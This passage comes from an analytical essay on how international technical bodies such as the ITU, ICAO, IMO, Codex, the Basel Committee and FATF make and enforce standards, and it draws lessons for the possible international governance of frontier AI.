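The regulations centre on the Table of Frequency Allocations, which divides the spectrum into bands and lists the services that may use each band, such as broadcasting, mobile phones or aircraft navigation. The entries can differ between three regions: roughly, Europe, Africa and the Middle East; the Americas; and the rest of Asia with Oceania. A service can have primary or secondary status. A secondary service must not interfere with a primary one and must accept interference from it.

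Governments that want a different rule for their own territory ask for a country footnote. One footnote lets Russia and several of its neighbours use frequencies between 645 and 862 MHz for aircraft navigation, although most of Europe has given part of that range to mobile phones. The footnote has the same legal force as the table, so these countries comply with the regulations even where they depart from the table. Phone networks just across the border may have to limit their signals to protect the navigation systems, so a conference will normally accept a new footnote only if the affected neighbours do not object.

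A government can also depart from the table without a footnote. Article 4.4 of the regulations allows it to license a station on a frequency that the table reserves for something else, provided the station does not interfere with stations that follow the rules and claims no protection from interference by them. This gives a country wide freedom to license a weak transmitter in an isolated valley, but it is too risky a basis for a billion-dollar satellite.

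A government protects its radio transmissions from interference by registering them with the ITU. When it licenses a transmitter that could affect other countries, it notifies the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau. For most satellites, it must first coordinate with governments that filed earlier for frequencies its system might disturb. The Bureau checks the notice against the frequency allocation table and the coordination rules. If the notice complies, the Bureau enters the assignment in the Master International Frequency Register, and later users must then protect it from interference. A satellite must normally be in use within seven years of the first filing, so a government cannot reserve frequencies indefinitely for one it never puts into use.

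If a government disputes the Bureau's decision, or two governments cannot resolve a case of interference, the matter can go to the Radio Regulations Board. The member states elect its 12 part-time members, who serve under the ITU's constitution as "custodians of an international public trust" and not as representatives of their countries. They stay out of decisions that directly concern their own governments. The Board also approves the detailed rules that the Bureau applies. A government that disagrees with the Board can appeal to the next conference. The Board's members are trustees in Majone's sense, but they cannot impose penalties.

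States still mostly comply because interference crosses borders in both directions. Medium-wave broadcasts can travel many hundreds of kilometres at night, and a single satellite can cover a third of the earth. If a government ignores the frequency table, its own stations are likely to suffer too, and its neighbours can soon trace the interference. Most spectrum rules resemble the choice of a common form in the previous section's two tables, where going alone is worth nothing to either side. Following the frequency table also lets a country buy mass-produced equipment instead of paying for special models.

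This incentive disappears when a government wants the interference. In 2024 Ukraine and several European Union countries complained to the Board about interference with satellites that carried television broadcasts. The Board concluded that the signals appeared to come from ground stations in Russia and occupied Crimea, and asked Russia to stop any deliberate interference at once. Complaints continued into 2025. The regulations gave the affected countries a public finding from a neutral body but no way to stop the jamming. The ITU's constitution also lets states run their military radio installations as they wish, and they need only avoid harmful interference as far as possible.

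### What the procedures cost in uniformity

All three organisations let experts write the first draft. This probably reduces uniformity the least, since the experts tend to share a training and a vocabulary. Even so, when the experts disagree, they often leave the difficult point to national officials. For example, a ship must meet many SOLAS requirements "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the government of its flag state. Two governments can comply fully with such a rule and still approve quite different equipment.

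Rules that can be adopted without unanimity are quicker to change and harder for one member to hold up. But some governments end up under a rule they did not want, and they can then depart from it openly or apply it badly. The audit scores suggest that weak application is common, although a shortage of money and inspectors, which a vote at ICAO does not fix, is often a more likely cause than opposition.

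The right to depart has the most obvious drawback, which is that rules become less uniform, but without it many governments would insist on a veto. The three versions differ in how easily other governments can see departures and plan for them. An ITU footnote is the clearest, because it appears in the treaty itself and neighbouring countries have had a chance to object. ICAO relies on governments to report their own differences, and many do so late or not at all, so a pilot cannot take a missing notice as proof that a country follows the standard. An objection to a SOLAS amendment is easy to see, but it covers the whole amendment, so it is more disruptive than a difference on one detail.

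In all these penalties, other states withhold something, whether recognition of a certificate, new routes or protection from interference, and this hurts only a government that needs it. An airline that flies only domestic routes loses nothing abroad if its government's oversight is poor. The same would be true of an AI developer that could earn enough at home.

Regular revision keeps the rules current but leaves several generations of them in use at once. Unless an amendment expressly provides otherwise, a SOLAS rule on ship structure applies only to ships whose construction begins after the rule enters into force, and ships commonly sail for 25 years or more. The Chicago Convention similarly exempts aircraft types whose makers submit a prototype for certification within three years of a new airworthiness standard's adoption. These exemptions make amendments much easier to pass, because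 governments do not have to make their shipowners and airlines scrap recently bought ships and aircraft.

IMO sometimes starts with a voluntary text for new technology, such as its code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Governments and companies will try out the code until 2030, and the Nautical Institute reports that IMO intends a mandatory version to enter into force in 2032. Until then, governments can set quite different rules for the same ship.

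## What happens when the disagreement is political?

A government that notifies a difference or asks for a footnote usually still wants the system to work. But in four disputes since 2012, over the internet, a livestock drug, aircraft emissions and ship emissions, governments disagreed about what the rule was for or whether there should be one, arguments that experts could inform but not settle.

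### Telecommunications: Dubai, 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a short treaty on how national networks connect and how operators pay one another. ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12)* (2012) describes the treaty's purpose in technical terms, as helping communication services connect and work together across borders. The previous version dated from 1988, when most operators were state monopolies. Delegates from 151 states met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise it, with 1,275 proposals between them, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012).

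The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2012) reported that the main dispute was whether the treaty would cover the internet. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed that governments should have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, but later withdrew the proposal. Many developing countries had more practical concerns, such as spam, fraud and falling income from international calls. The United States and its allies wanted to leave the internet's technical management to private bodies, and feared that treaty articles on security or spam would give governments a pretext for censorship.

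Negotiators tried to proceed by consensus and dropped the most contested proposals. Access Now, a digital-rights group, noted that the final text had no rules on routing traffic and did not make the sending network pay for delivery. But the text contained short articles on security and unsolicited bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution on the internet came with it. On the evening before the signing, Iran forced a vote on a line in the preamble about states' right of access to international telecommunication services. The line passed 77 to 33, and the American delegation then announced it would not sign.

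Eighty-nine states signed the 2012 treaty and 55 did not, including the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. Khalil (2012) reported that the conference chairman asked the 55 "to think again". According to ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?*, the 2012 treaty applies only between its parties. The 1988 treaty still binds the others and governs relations between a party and a non-party. A call from a signatory state to the United States therefore remained under the 1988 rules. In *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* (2012), Fierce Wireless expected little short-term effect from having two treaties. ITU expert groups later reviewed the 2012 text but could not agree on whether to revise it.

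Ten months before the Dubai signing, 153 states signed the revised Radio Regulations, according to Satellite Markets' *153 countries Sign Treaty Governing Spectrum and Satellite orbits at WARC 2012* (2012). The ITU ran both conferences, so its membership and procedures do not explain the difference in signatures. A state that ignores the Radio Regulations risks interference with its own broadcasts. The United States lost very little by refusing to sign the Dubai text, because its operators already exchanged most of their traffic under private contracts.

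### Food: two votes on ractopamine

Farmers add ractopamine to feed to make pigs and cattle leaner. The technical question before the Codex Alimentarius Commission was how much of the drug could safely remain in meat. Experts convened by the UN's food and health agencies had set a safe daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight and proposed limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. At those limits, a person weighing 60 kilograms would have to eat 6 kilograms of muscle a day to reach that daily intake, but only about 670 grams of kidney.

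The European Food Safety Authority had objected in 2009 that the main human study of ractopamine, on six healthy men, was too small to establish any safe intake. China objected that its people eat a lot of offal, including lungs, for which there was no proposed limit. These were scientific points, but the EU and China also had political reasons to oppose the limits. The EU had banned growth-promoting drugs of this type in 1996, and European consumers disliked them at any dose. China had banned them after people fell ill from pork containing a related drug. The United States, Canada and Brazil, which allowed ractopamine and wanted to export meat from treated animals, argued that Codex should decide on the scientific evidence alone.

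Under Codex's rules, members are to seek consensus first and vote only if that fails. A measure then passes with a simple majority of the votes cast. In July 2012 the commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. If one supporter had voted against them, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

Neither the EU nor China changed its rules. Russia barred American meat over ractopamine early in 2013. The United States never challenged the European or Chinese ban at the WTO, although the Codex limits would have helped its case. In 2019 two large meat companies, Tyson and the American arm of JBS, stopped buying pigs raised on ractopamine so that they could sell more pork to China. In a 2020 trade deal, China promised to assess the drug's risks but not to lift the ban.

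### Aviation: the European charge and ICAO's scheme

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to surrender an emissions allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide from flights to or from its airports. The emissions were easy to calculate from the fuel burned. The political question was whether Europe could charge for an entire flight from Beijing to Frankfurt, most of which is outside European airspace. The EU argued that governments had left aviation emissions to ICAO in 1997 and that ICAO had still not put a price on them. The United States and China saw the charge as an infringement of their sovereignty. China also held that developing countries should not carry the same burden as rich ones.

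No international body voted on the European charge before it began, but 26 of the 36 states on ICAO's Council had backed a declaration against it in November 2011. The European Court of Justice upheld the charge a month later. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and Airbus soon complained that China was delaying orders for its long-haul jets. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to bar American airlines from complying.

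In November 2012 the European Commission proposed to suspend the charge for flights to and from other continents, to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure. The charge still applied to flights within Europe. ICAO's Assembly adopted its measure in October 2016 without a recorded vote, though some members entered reservations. Under the scheme, known as CORSIA, airlines buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, but only for emissions above a baseline. The scheme does not cap emissions. Until 2027, countries could choose whether to take part.

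When the pandemic cut air traffic, ICAO's Council changed the baseline for the first three years to 2019 alone, because including 2020 would have lowered it. International traffic stayed below the 2019 level, so airlines had nothing to offset for 2021 to 2023. In 2023 the EU extended its exemption for most long-haul flights to the end of 2026.

### Shipping: the net-zero framework

In 2023 IMO's members agreed to bring emissions from international shipping to net zero by or around 2050. Their draft plan for doing so, the net-zero framework, combines a fuel standard with a price on emissions (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025*, 2025). The fuel standard has two targets for the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. In 2028 the easier target would be 4 per cent below a reference level and the harder one 17 per cent below it (Gabbatiss, *Nations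 agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, 2025). Shipowners would pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier one.

Suppose a ship emits 10,000 tonnes a year and makes no improvement. It misses the easier target by 400 tonnes, which costs $152,000, and the 1,300 tonnes between the targets cost another $130,000. The total is $282,000, or about $28 per tonne emitted. Pacific island states wanted a levy of at least $150 on every tonne, which would have cost this ship $1.5 million.

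The islands wanted the money for climate action and argued that a lower price would not keep warming to 1.5°C. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others argued that a levy would make exports and food more expensive, and preferred a system in which ships trade credits. The framework was a compromise based on a proposal from Singapore. The United States rejected any price on emissions and left the April 2025 talks halfway through. Saudi Arabia then called for a vote, and the framework passed by 63 votes to 16, with 25 abstentions. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted for it. The Pacific islands abstained because they considered it too weak.

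Approval only allowed the text to go forward for adoption at a special session in October. Before then, the United States put pressure on other governments directly. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2025), it warned of "reciprocal measures" in April and, on the eve of the session, made threats including sanctions, visa restrictions, port fees and limits on access to American ports. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* reports that delegates from many developing countries called this pressure "bullying".

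On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote to adjourn for a year. IMO's lawyers advised that the motion to adjourn came first, according to the environmental group Seas At Risk. The motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted to adjourn, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus moved from support to abstention. Some Pacific states that had abstained in April now backed the framework as better than nothing.

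The special session was due to resume on 4 December 2026 but never did. A working group had failed to agree on a text the week before, and several governments had begun to argue that mandatory payments fall outside the treaty annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). IMO's regular environment committee used the day instead and approved an outline for a weaker measure, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). A single target would replace the two targets and later split in two, though the outline gives neither the date nor the numbers. Shipowners that missed the target could invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into a fund.

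Governments have not formally abandoned the original framework. If they prefer the new measure, they would have to approve a text in April 2027 and adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Ships would start to comply in 2030 at the earliest. Tonga warned that the outline merely postponed the main arguments, and Tuvalu threatened to take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

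### Technical work during a war

Open conflict has damaged technical work less than one might expect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it put hundreds of aircraft leased from foreign companies on its own register without the consent of the countries where they were already registered. In June ICAO declared a significant safety concern about Russia, the same warning it had given Thailand. In October Russia was not re-elected to the ICAO Council. But it stayed a member of ICAO, and the organisation continued to amend its annexes. In December 2023, with the war still going on, 151 states signed a new revision of the Radio Regulations.

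Governments have reached agreement even in the commission that manages marine life in the Southern Ocean, which decides by consensus and so gives Russia and Ukraine each a veto. In 2022 China and Russia blocked a plan to merge and enlarge two protected areas, arguing that its backers had not justified the enlargement. According to *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), the backers then went back to the original boundaries. The commission approved the revised plan in 2023, and the Antarctic Treaty parties adopted it the following year.

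The same contrast appeared within IMO's environment committee in spring 2026. The committee could not agree on the net-zero framework, but it did adopt limits on sulphur and nitrogen pollution for a large area of the North-East Atlantic, as inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reported. The limits and the framework belong to the same annex, and IMO had planned to adopt both in October 2025, so the adjournment probably delayed the limits by about six months. A body that packages a contested rule with an uncontested one risks delaying both.

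The shared rules that survived these conflicts either placed little burden on their opponents or were ones their opponents also needed. Russia wanted to keep flying abroad and to keep its satellites free of interference, but it had no comparable interest in a price on shipping emissions.

### Is a narrow majority enough?

The ractopamine vote supports the view that a narrow majority produces a standard in name only, at least for the governments that lost. But an earlier Codex vote shows that a narrow result can still have legal consequences. In 1995 the commission adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada challenged the European ban on such beef at the WTO and won in 1998, because the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban anyway and accepted American tariffs on more than $100 million of its exports a year.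 Complying would have meant allowing the sale of meat that many Europeans did not want, whereas in the sardines dispute it had meant changing a label.

The size of the majority seems to matter less than who is in the minority. The shipping framework won 80 per cent of the votes cast in April 2025, a far larger share than the ractopamine limits won, and its supporters included the EU and China. It stalled after the United States began to threaten other countries. This fits Drezner's claim that effective rules need agreement among the great powers. The ractopamine case fits it too, since two of the three largest markets rejected the limits and meat companies changed their practices to suit one of those markets.

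### Threats made outside the room

The United States has a small merchant fleet, so IMO's tonnage test gives it little power. When the United States walked out in April 2025, the vote went ahead without it. By October it was pressuring other governments with threats involving its ports, visas and sanctions, and support for the framework fell. The threats probably contributed, but the votes do not show how much. Hoffmann and Bhatt report in *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* that shipowners in Greece, Cyprus and Malta were also worried about the cost and the supply of fuel. China changed its vote too, although it is much harder to intimidate than most members.

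Opting out would not have protected American shipowners, because their ships could still have faced the framework's requirements in foreign ports. Under MARPOL, the pollution convention, a party that rejects an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, and other parties must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than their own. The European aviation charge would also have applied to foreign companies whatever their governments wanted. Governments that disliked either rule therefore had a strong reason to stop it altogether. By contrast, the United States could decline to sign in Dubai, and the EU and China could keep their bans on ractopamine without threatening anyone.

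Some threats are meant to improve a deal. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union over rates that made it cheap to send packages from China. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) argues that leaving would have caused chaos for American businesses, and that the United States used the threat to force a renegotiation. Members agreed on new rates in 2019, and the United States stayed. They could agree because all sides wanted a working postal network and disagreed only about the price of using it. In the shipping talks, the United States opposed any mandatory price on emissions, so changing the amount could not have satisfied it.

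### Is a weak rule better than no rule?

ICAO's offsetting scheme has produced at least one lasting benefit, a common method for measuring and reporting emissions that airlines must use even if their countries do not take part in the offsetting. Governments could use that method for a stricter scheme later. But the existing scheme is a weak way to reduce emissions. Gabbatiss put the shipping framework's higher price, $380, at roughly a hundred times the average price of credits in the aviation scheme in 2022 and 20 times their price in 2025.

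Whether the ICAO scheme was a net gain depends on what the EU would have done without it. If the EU would have given way to American and Chinese pressure anyway, the scheme was a gain. But if the EU would eventually have restored its charge on long-haul flights, the weaker global scheme may have replaced a stronger regional one by giving Europe a reason to keep extending the exemption. The EU retreated in 2012, four years before ICAO had a scheme to offer, which makes the first possibility more likely.

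Shipping has a similar problem. The EU already has its own rules on marine fuel, and adoption of the IMO framework would have led it to consider changing them. A weak global rule would cover more ships, but it could also loosen the rules where they are now strictest. Without a global rule, an owner might pay extra for a cleaner fuel in one port and get no credit for it in the next, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The December outline does not yet solve this, because its targets lack the numbers owners need to order engines. A weak rule is more likely to be worth having if it sets a common measurement, leaves stricter regional rules in place and has a fixed date for review.

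### The reply from defenders of voting

Opponents of the shipping framework argued that it lacked the consensus needed to implement it. Supporters of majority voting can answer that seeking consensus did not help either. Before the April 2025 meeting, more than 60 countries supported a levy on all shipping emissions, and an analysis cited by Gabbatiss found that they probably had enough votes to win. They gave up the levy for a much weaker framework to attract wider support. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed the framework too, and in December 2026 the talks moved on to something even weaker.

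The framework also never lost a vote on its merits. Adjournment needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49. Adoption needed two-thirds, or 71 votes if the same governments had taken part, so supporters would have had to win over 22 of the 57 that voted to adjourn. That would have been difficult, though Seas At Risk notes that not every government that wanted a delay opposed the framework. In September 2026 observers thought that at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system of pricing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). The talks in December still ended without a vote.

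One reason for caution was that objections under the tonnage test could still have blocked the framework after its adoption. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, reported that the US State Department counted Liberia and Panama, which have large ship registries, among the countries that supported its push for alternatives. Defenders of voting could reply that formal objections would at least have shown publicly which governments were blocking the rule. Under consensus, a government can often prevent a decision just by asking for more time.

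Codex members still use votes, and in 2023 they adopted limits for zilpaterol, a drug similar to ractopamine, over European opposition. Countries that import meat but cannot afford to assess such drugs themselves can use these limits whatever Europe decides. A majority decision works best when the states that want a rule can benefit from it even if other states reject it. It worked poorly in Dubai because the signatories still had to deal with the non-signatories under the old treaty. Supporters of the shipping framework had a better case for forcing a vote, since they could have applied the rule to their opponents' ships in their own ports.

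## Can a small club of states set standards for everyone?

Governments can also get around a deadlock in a universal organisation by writing a standard in a smaller group and relying on other countries to follow it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has set standards for bank capital this way since the 1980s, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has done the same for laws against money laundering. Neither has a founding treaty or any power to bind a government, yet countries that belong to neither group have rewritten their laws to match these standards.

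### The Basel Committee

Central bank governors from a group of rich economies set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks unpaid. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial regulator, KNF. The members are central banks and bank supervisors, and they decide by consensus. Under the committee's *Charter*, their decisions have no legal force, but members promise to put the standards into national law by an agreed date and to let the committee review the result. The standards are minimums, so a member may set stricter rules.

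The best-known standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, which is mainly shareholders' money. Banks need more capital for riskier loans. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies, which counts in full, and $100 million in mortgages, which counts at 30 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets are $130 million. Under Basel III, the standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the bank needs shareholders' equity of 7 per cent of that amount, or $9.1 million, including a buffer.

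Large banks may estimate the risk weights with their own models, which tend to give lower figures. In December 2017 the committee agreed on the final part of Basel III, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the bank's model put its risk-weighted assets at $80 million, this floor would raise them to about $94 million, and the required equity from $5.6 million to $6.6 million. For a bank with a trillion dollars in similar loans, the required equity would rise by about $5 billion.

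Since 2012 the Basel Committee has compared each member's rules with the committee's standards and published a grade. *Basel Committee at 50*, from the Indian research institute NCAER, reports that some jurisdictions found the assessments too mechanical, and that the process exposed ambiguities in the standards. In 2014 the assessors graded the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because it had exempted many derivatives trades with companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption and faced no penalty.

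### Basel III, nine years on

Members were supposed to apply the final rules from January 2022, but the committee moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of them in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risk to January 2027. Until 2032, it also lets banks use lower weights for some companies and mortgages when they calculate the floor. The United Kingdom chose January 2027 for most of the package and 2028 for the models that banks use for trading risk.

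The United States is further behind. Its regulators proposed rules in 2023 that went well beyond the Basel text, but dropped them after opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). Those rules would have covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. The regulators' new proposal, issued in March 2026, would be mandatory in full only for the largest and most international banks. It would reduce the capital these banks need by up to 4.8 per cent according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026), or by 2.4 per cent according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the regulators set no deadline for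 banks to comply. The rules were still proposals in July, when the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) appeared.

A cut in capital requirements does not necessarily breach the Basel standard, because national rules can start out above the minimum. The American proposal is stricter than Basel in one respect, since it would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk. The bigger failure is the delay, which has spread. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its rules by a year to wait for clarity about American plans, and the European Commission cited delays elsewhere when it postponed the rules on trading risk. Every government benefits if foreign banks hold more capital, because banking crises cross borders, but its own banks can compete more easily if they hold less. Bank capital is therefore partly a cooperation problem,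 and publishing a grade does little to penalize governments that fall behind.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments created FATF in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other countries. FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries and territories, including the United States, China and Russia, though it suspended Russia in February 2023. Nine regional bodies cover most of the rest of the world. FATF's 40 recommendations describe the laws and powers a government needs, for example to make banks report suspicious payments or to find out who really owns a company.

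Experts from other countries check whether a government follows the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure, known as mutual evaluation. A team of about five, including specialists in law, finance and policing, studies the country's documents and spends about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, all FATF members meet in a plenary and settle the final text of the report. According to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), the report rates the country's laws against each recommendation and uses 11 outcomes to rate how well the system works in practice.

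FATF updates two public lists three times a year. The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two. The grey list covers countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under an action plan. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries in June, and FATF removed four of them in October.

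The pressure on a grey-listed country comes from national regulators and, above all, from banks, although FATF does not ask anyone to penalise the country. Suppose an importer in Kenya, which was on the June list, wants to pay an American supplier. The importer's bank probably has no branch in the United States, so it sends the dollars through an account at a larger bank in New York, an arrangement called correspondent banking. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury tells American banks to consider FATF's lists when they review their risk policies. The New York bank may earn little from the Kenyan account and could face a large fine if it misses a criminal payment. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in a case involving more than $400 million in payments linked to a laundering network, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI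 alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). The New York bank may therefore add checks, raise its fees or close the account.

Regulators outside FATF also pass on the warning. The Bahamas is not a member, but its Securities Commission's *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to take the grey list into account.

### How much does grey-listing cost?

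*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), found that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when FATF grey-lists a country. This is the most widely quoted estimate, and it is based on quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 from 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the list.

FATF lists countries that already have problems, and those problems may put off investors anyway. To isolate the effect of the listing, Kida and Paetzold had to control for other influences, such as interest rates, credit ratings and exchange rates. Counting different versions and combinations of these, they had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression to handle well. They chose among them with lasso, a method that picks the coefficients β that minimise

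average squared prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|).

The second term penalises large coefficients, so lasso sets a coefficient to zero if its variable adds little to the prediction. A higher λ removes more variables. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing and every variable that either lasso run selected. The second lasso run matters because omitting a variable that strongly predicts listing can distort the result even if that variable only moderately affects inflows.

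The 7.6 per cent refers to quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, it means about $760 million less in a quarter, whereas 7.6 per cent of annual GDP would be about $3 billion. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent.

Only 0.7 per cent of the observations involved a listing. When Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the sample to give these more weight, the estimate stayed between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent. It was more sensitive to the length of the period they studied. The main result covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and the estimate drops to 4.8 per cent when they use only one. A longer period captures the reactions of investors who expected the listing, but it can also pick up the effects of unrelated bad news. Lasso also cannot correct for unmeasured influences.

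Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect. Their data ran to 2024 and covered 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter in the same $40 billion economy. They also found a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when they compared flows just before and after FATF published its decisions. Slow changes in a country's economy should not cause a sudden drop on that date. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

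The lower range seems the better guide, because it is based on more listings and supported by two quite different methods. Even that is a substantial cost for a measure that imposes no formal restrictions. But both studies measure money moving through official channels, and some of the missing money may have moved to informal ones. Neither study shows that grey-listing reduces money laundering.

### What a small group does well

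A small group can write rules quickly. By the end of October 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, FATF had adopted eight new recommendations on the financing of terrorism, whereas ICAO usually takes about two years over a standard. But countries can still be slow to adopt the rules, as they have been with the final Basel III rules.

The members also have the expertise and authority to apply the standards they write. The Basel Committee's charter expects each representative to be senior enough to commit their institution, so many of the people who agree on a standard later help turn it into national rules. Because the members supervise most of the world's large banks, a standard they all apply covers much of the market even if no other country follows it.

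Countries outside the Basel Committee widely adopt its standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. Their regulators can comment on drafts, attend some working groups as observers and join a consultative forum, but they cannot block a decision. The committee wrote its rules mainly for large international banks, so a country with a few small lenders may have little use for much of the detail. Its government may still adopt them because foreign investors and supervisors treat Basel compliance as a sign of a sound banking system. Compliance by outsiders therefore does not show that they have good reason to accept the rules as legitimate.

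Outsiders may also adopt the standards in law without applying them effectively. A parliament under pressure can copy a law within months, but training investigators and judges takes years. In the world's least developed countries, 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed had a low rating for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Low capacity explains much of this. In October 2026 FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for such countries so that they can start with the most important reforms, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported.

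### The United States as a member

FATF has grey-listed its own members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. It has not grey-listed the United States, though in 2016 it gave the country its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. Congress responded to long-standing criticism on this point by passing a law in 2021 that required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*).

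FATF published its next evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. The country received one of the top two ratings on 9 of the 11 outcomes, but its rating on ownership was again "low". According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the report at length, the original rules would have covered 32 million companies, but evaluators expected the new ones to cover about 11,667 foreign companies a year.

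The United States has three years to complete a list of improvements and must report on its progress. This is closer monitoring than Canada received after its own 2026 evaluation, but the United States was not grey-listed. FATF does not seem to have bent its rules, because a country with such good results in other areas would not normally be a candidate for listing. But a listing would probably have little effect on the United States, because few foreign banks could stop dealing with American ones. Grey-listing hurts other countries largely because their banks need dollars and the banks that supply dollars fear American regulators.

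The 2021 law suggests that a bad grade can help reformers within a powerful country while they have the votes, but the grade did not protect them once the government changed its position.

### When outsiders have to follow

The first Basel standard owed much to American and British control over access to the two leading international banking centres, New York and London. In 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed on a capital standard between themselves. Japanese and European banks wanted to operate in both cities, and their governments had reason to fear that the two countries would apply the standard to foreign banks too. The whole Basel Committee agreed on a common standard the next year.

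A club's standards are likely to spread when its members control something that outsiders need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Lagarda and Verastegui's results fit this pattern, since the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Iran and North Korea, by contrast, have spent years on the black list without doing what FATF asks. Sanctions had already cut them off from most of the banking system, so they had less to lose. Drezner's theory is also consistent with this pattern, since the largest markets have the most access to withhold.

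Members also have to be willing to restrict access, and someone has to face a penalty for letting the wrong people in. FATF can leave much of this to banks, which fear fines, so its members do not need to agree on a new penalty for each country. A club for frontier AI would need similar control over access to something such as advanced chips. That control weakens if outsiders find a substitute. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that people in grey-listed countries may turn to stablecoins (digital tokens whose value usually follows the dollar) or to informal transfer networks, which regulators find harder to monitor.

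## Why does control of shared infrastructure stay national?

A club for frontier AI could restrict access to data centres, chips and trained models, all of which lie within some country's jurisdiction. European governments had strong technical reasons to manage air traffic and the power grid jointly, because jets cross small countries in minutes and the continental grid runs at a single frequency. They set common rules for both, but mostly kept control of their own airspace and national grids.

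### Europe's upper airspace

In the 1950s a pilot flying over Europe might have to make 30 radio calls and change frequency up to 15 times, according to ICAO. Planners therefore proposed dividing upper airspace into a few large regions, based on operational needs instead of political borders and run by an international organisation. Belgium, France, West Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed a convention creating that organisation, Eurocontrol, in December 1960. The convention entered into force in 1963.

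By then France and Britain had made clear that they would not hand over their own upper airspace, mainly because their air forces used it. The other four governments agreed in 1964 to share a control centre at Maastricht, which opened in 1972. It covers Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. Before the pandemic it handled more than 1.9 million flights a year, according to ATC Network's *Aviation leaders meet in Maastricht to mark 50 years of cross-border cooperation*. An international organisation's staff direct aircraft over four countries, but no other centre in Europe works this way.

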